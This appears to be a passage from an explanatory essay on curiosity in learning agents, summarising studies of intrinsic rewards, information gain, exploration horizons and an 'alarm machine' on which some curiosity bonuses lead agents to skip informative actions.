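Training could also produce curiosity. One reader of *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, an essay on the same side as Yudkowsky and Soares, replied that deep networks learn curiosity from reward just as they learn any other capability. According to this reply, curiosity emerges only if the environment has some novelty, but not so much that information becomes worthless. The agent must also be able to use what it learns, which is why plants are never curious, and it must have enough time left for learning to be worthwhile.

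Training for reward does not always produce exploration, though. In Norman and Clune's experiments, networks trained this way often learned not to explore when exploring initially reduced their reward. An intrinsic reward may therefore be useful during training even if the finished agent can do without it.

### Curiosity as an estimate of future usefulness

In *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, Dubey and Griffiths ask what a learner should investigate and propose that curiosity is how people approximate the answer. In their model, an agent will encounter some stimuli again and earns a reward whenever it responds correctly. Each stimulus has a probability *p* of coming next and a probability *c* that the agent would respond to it correctly. The value of the agent's knowledge is the sum of *p* × *c* over all stimuli.

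If the agent has seen a stimulus *h* times and learns at rate *a*, then *c* = 1 − e^(−*ah*). Curiosity about the stimulus is the rate at which another exposure would increase the value of the agent's knowledge:

curiosity = *p* × *a* × e^(−*ah*).

Suppose *a* = 0.5 and the agent has seen three stimuli 0, 2 and 8 times. It would respond correctly to them 0%, 63% and 98% of the time. If all three are equally likely to come next, its curiosity about them is in the ratio 1 to 0.37 to 0.02, so it should investigate the new one. If the probability of seeing a stimulus again is proportional to *h*, the number of times the agent has already seen it, the ratio becomes 0 to 0.74 to 0.15, and the agent should investigate the one it partly knows. This could explain why people prefer novelty in some studies and things they are moderately sure about in others.

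Dubey and Griffiths tested part of this model with 209 participants, who had 30 practice guesses to divide among an easy, a medium and a hard game. They could then win a bonus on one of the three. When each game was equally likely to be the bonus game, participants used about 14 guesses on the medium game and 9 on the hard one. Another group, who knew that the hard game had an 80% chance of being the bonus game, used about 9 on the medium game and 16 on the hard one.

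These participants were practicing for money, so they may have worked out which practice would be useful. Dubey and Griffiths count any search for information as curiosity, whatever the motive. Their results show that people investigate what they expect to need, but not that a separate drive makes them do it.

They also acknowledge that people can be curious about things that are not useful to know. Knowing who committed a fictional murder is useless, but detective shows imitate a situation in which the answer would matter a great deal. They call these shows "the donuts of curiosity" because the shows exploit a useful drive, as donuts exploit a taste for sugar and fat. An agent that could estimate usefulness accurately would not have this weakness, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's position.

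The model also leaves out the reward that an agent gives up by exploring. If the agent will encounter *N* more stimuli instead of one, every exposure becomes *N* times as valuable, so the order of preference stays the same. *N* would matter if the agent had to choose between learning and earning a reward now.

### Curiosity as a separate goal

Peterson and Verstynen, in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, argue that exploration does not have to serve reward. They conjecture that information and reward are equally important for survival, and that curiosity is sufficient for all exploration wherever learning is possible. They measure the value of an observation by how much it changes the agent's memory, even if what the agent learns is useless or false. At each point, the agent pursues information or reward, whichever is worth more. It stops exploring when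 the value of further information falls below a threshold they call boredom.

In simulated slot-machine games, this agent usually earned about as much as standard methods or slightly more. It did much better in a game where the best of ten machines got worse for the first 20 plays and then improved. It also depended less on well-chosen settings. A separate curiosity drive may therefore be a robust way to explore when designers know little about the task.

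The conjecture of equal importance is harder to defend because it requires an exchange rate between information and reward. In the two-machine problem, the first play of the untested machine yields 0.28 bits of information on average, while the known machine pays 0.6. An agent that compared these numbers directly would stay with the known machine however many plays were left. If the designer measured the same payouts in units ten times as large, the known machine would pay 0.06, and the agent would try the untested machine even on its last play. A reward maximizer explores if at least four plays are left, whatever the units.

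Peterson and Verstynen concede that they replaced an unsolvable problem with a related one they can solve. Their rule is optimal for the combined goal of information and reward, not for reward alone. They also can't yet derive the right boredom threshold, which determines how long exploration lasts. A reward maximizer calculates that duration from the number of rewards left.

### Curiosity has a horizon of its own

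Sun and colleagues studied an agent that receives no extrinsic reward and tries only to learn as much as possible about its environment. They measure learning by information gain. If *P* is the agent's old probability for each possible environment and *P*′ the new one, the gain from an observation is

the sum of *P*′ × log₂(*P*′/*P*) over all possible environments.

An observation has a gain of zero if it leaves every probability unchanged, and a gain of 1 bit if it settles a question with two equally likely answers.

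With τ actions left, the value of an action is its expected immediate gain plus the expected value of acting optimally with τ − 1 left:

*q*(*h*, *a*; τ) = *g*(*h*, *a*) + E[max over *a*′ of *q*(*h*′, *a*′; τ − 1)].

Here *g* is the expected immediate gain, *h* is the agent's history, and *h*′ is the history after the next observation. This is backward induction with information in place of rewards.

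The best action for a curious agent therefore also depends on how many actions it has left. Suppose an agent gains 0.3 bits per step in its present room and could gain 1 bit by entering another, but only after two steps that reveal nothing. With two actions left, it should stay and gain 0.6 bits, but with three it should leave, because it would gain 1 bit instead of 0.9.

In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, a corridor of 50 states connected two groups of five states. The corridor was entirely predictable, but moves within each group had random results that the agent had to learn about. A Q-learning agent rewarded for immediate information gain stayed in the first group, because it soon had nothing left to learn in the corridor. An agent that planned for later information gain kept crossing between the groups and learned fastest, especially early on.

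Over an endless horizon, an agent's expected total information gain can grow without limit, so Sun and colleagues discount future gains. For example, an agent that starts with a uniform prior and flips a coin with an unknown bias gains an average of 1.2 bits in total after 10 flips, 2.7 after 100 and 4.4 after 1,000.

The coin also shows that learning more about the world doesn't always help an agent earn more reward. After 100 flips, an agent that has to bet on the likelier side picks correctly about 96% of the time, and its mistakes lose it little reward because they happen when the coin is nearly fair. The next 900 flips add another 1.6 bits of information about the coin but hardly improve the agent's bets.

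### The alarm machine

A curiosity reward can also draw an agent away from information, as with the television showing static. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a bonus that never fades can lead to worse policies. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, construct a machine on which several well-known rewards lead an agent to pass up information even when it maximizes them perfectly.

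The machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display blank. Play mode doesn't reveal this, but the display keeps showing digits in random colors, and the agent controls the digits. The agent already knows how the display works, so the display has nothing to teach it. In both modes, the agent sees on every other step whether the alarm is ringing.

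The first example is a count bonus, which gives the agent 1/√*n* the *n*th time an observation appears. After inspection, almost every observation is the same blank, so the bonus keeps shrinking. An active display spreads the observations over more values. Over 1,000 steps, the total bonus is at most 64 after inspection, while one simple way of playing yields about 104. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximizes this bonus skips inspection at any horizon of 64 steps or more. They chose 64 to simplify the proof, and the exact threshold may be lower.

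A surprise reward is larger for observations the agent considered less likely. Both modes are equally surprising at startup. After that, each random color on the active display brings 1 bit of surprise, and a blank display brings none. The alarm is also at least as surprising to an agent that hasn't inspected as to one that has. The best policy therefore skips inspection at every discount factor between 0 and 1. Looking further ahead only increases the incentive to play, because the colors alone add a discounted total of 4.7 bits at γ = 0.9 and 50 bits at γ = 0.99.

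An agent that maximizes information gain makes the opposite choice. Suppose the alarm has a 50% chance of never ringing, a 25% chance of ringing at the first opportunity, a 12.5% chance at the second, and so on. Inspection gains 1 bit immediately. An agent that skips it still learns something each time the alarm stays silent, and after ten silent opportunities the probability that the alarm will still ring is only 1 in 1,025. By then, inspection's average advantage has shrunk from 1 bit to about 0.006 bits. The advantage stays above zero at every finite horizon, so inspection is still better. It is also better at every discount factor below 1.

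However, if the agent counts all future information without discounting, the total is 2 bits with or without inspection, so the agent has no reason to prefer either option.

| Reward | Horizon | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | 64 steps or more | Play |
| Count bonus | Endless, undiscounted | Either |
| Surprise | Endless, any γ between 0 and 1 | Play |
| Information gain | Any finite number of steps | Inspect |
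| Information gain | Endless, any γ between 0 and 1 | Inspect |
| Information gain | Endless, undiscounted | Either |

*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) reports that agents rewarded for information gain explored more thoroughly than agents rewarded for novelty. This held both for a simple agent that kept a table of states and for Dreamer, an agent that learns a neural-network model of its environment.

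### What makes one policy more informative

Viteri and colleagues needed a standard of exploration that didn't depend on any of these rewards. Suppose one person inspects the machine, another plays with it, and both record everything they see. The first can forge a record of playing by copying the alarm observations and inventing random colors. The forgery has the same statistics as a real record, whatever the alarm is going to do.

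The second person can't forge a record of inspecting. If the alarm has been silent so far, they don't know whether it will ring later or never, so they have to guess what inspection would have revealed. Whatever method they use, they will be wrong at least half the time in one of these two cases. However long they wait, the alarm could still ring later.

By this criterion, one policy is at least as informative as another if its records can be used to imitate the other's to any desired accuracy. The method of imitation must work in every possible world without revealing which one is real. There is no time limit on collecting the records. On the alarm machine, inspection is strictly more informative than play.

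Undiscounted information gain is a reliable guide to this kind of exploration when the number of possible worlds is finite and each has a positive prior probability. Viteri and colleagues prove that, if there are also finitely many actions and observations, a strictly more informative policy always has a higher total information gain. If some available policy is at least as informative as every other, such policies are exactly the ones with the highest total. The same is true of a reward based on squared changes in the agent's beliefs.

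The condition matters because information gain measures average uncertainty, while the criterion requires accuracy in every world. If there are four equally likely worlds and a forgery's average error is 1%, its error can't exceed 4% in any of them. The alarm machine has infinitely many worlds, and later alarms are less likely. An agent's average uncertainty can therefore fall to zero even though the agent still can't rule out a very late alarm from its record.

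Discounting removes the guarantee even when there are finitely many worlds. Suppose one action reveals 1 bit immediately and nothing afterward, while another reveals both that bit and a second one, but only after three steps. The second action is strictly more informative, but its discounted gain is 2γ³, which exceeds the first action's gain of 1 only if γ is above about 0.79. With a lower γ, a curious agent would choose the first action.

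With some rewards, looking further ahead leads to worse choices. In another of the paper's examples, one action reveals four bits at once, while another reveals only three of them, one at a time. A reward equal to the total absolute change in the agent's beliefs gives 1.875 for the first action and 1 + γ + γ² for the second. If γ is above about 0.56, the agent chooses the second action and learns less, because several smaller changes in belief earn more in total than one large change. Information gain gives 4 for the first action and at most 3 for the second, so it leads to the right choice at every γ.

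These results describe agents that perfectly maximize an intrinsic reward and receive no other reward. A real agent may inspect by accident during training, and its designers can reduce the bonus over time. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that increases with every improvement in exploration, even with infinitely many worlds, but prove that no general algorithm can calculate it.

### When the most informative choice earns less

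The most informative policy available can earn less reward than another policy. If no reward depends on the alarm, a reward maximizer gains nothing by inspecting, but an agent that maximizes information gain would inspect anyway.

Suppose instead that the machine's maker pays the agent 3 for correctly guessing, right after startup, whether the alarm will ever ring. Without inspection, the agent expects to earn 1.5, so knowing the answer is worth another 1.5. If the agent also earns 0.1 for each step the display is active, inspection permanently ends that income, so it is worthwhile only if fewer than 15 steps remain.

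In this version, a longer horizon gives the reward maximizer less reason to inspect. The agent can use the information only once, but inspecting lowers its reward at every later step. The maze with one-way doors had a similar problem, since the agent couldn't return to the other room after its test. An agent that estimates the value of information would take both the single use and the lasting loss into account. A curiosity drive based on information gain would lead the agent to inspect no matter how many steps remained.
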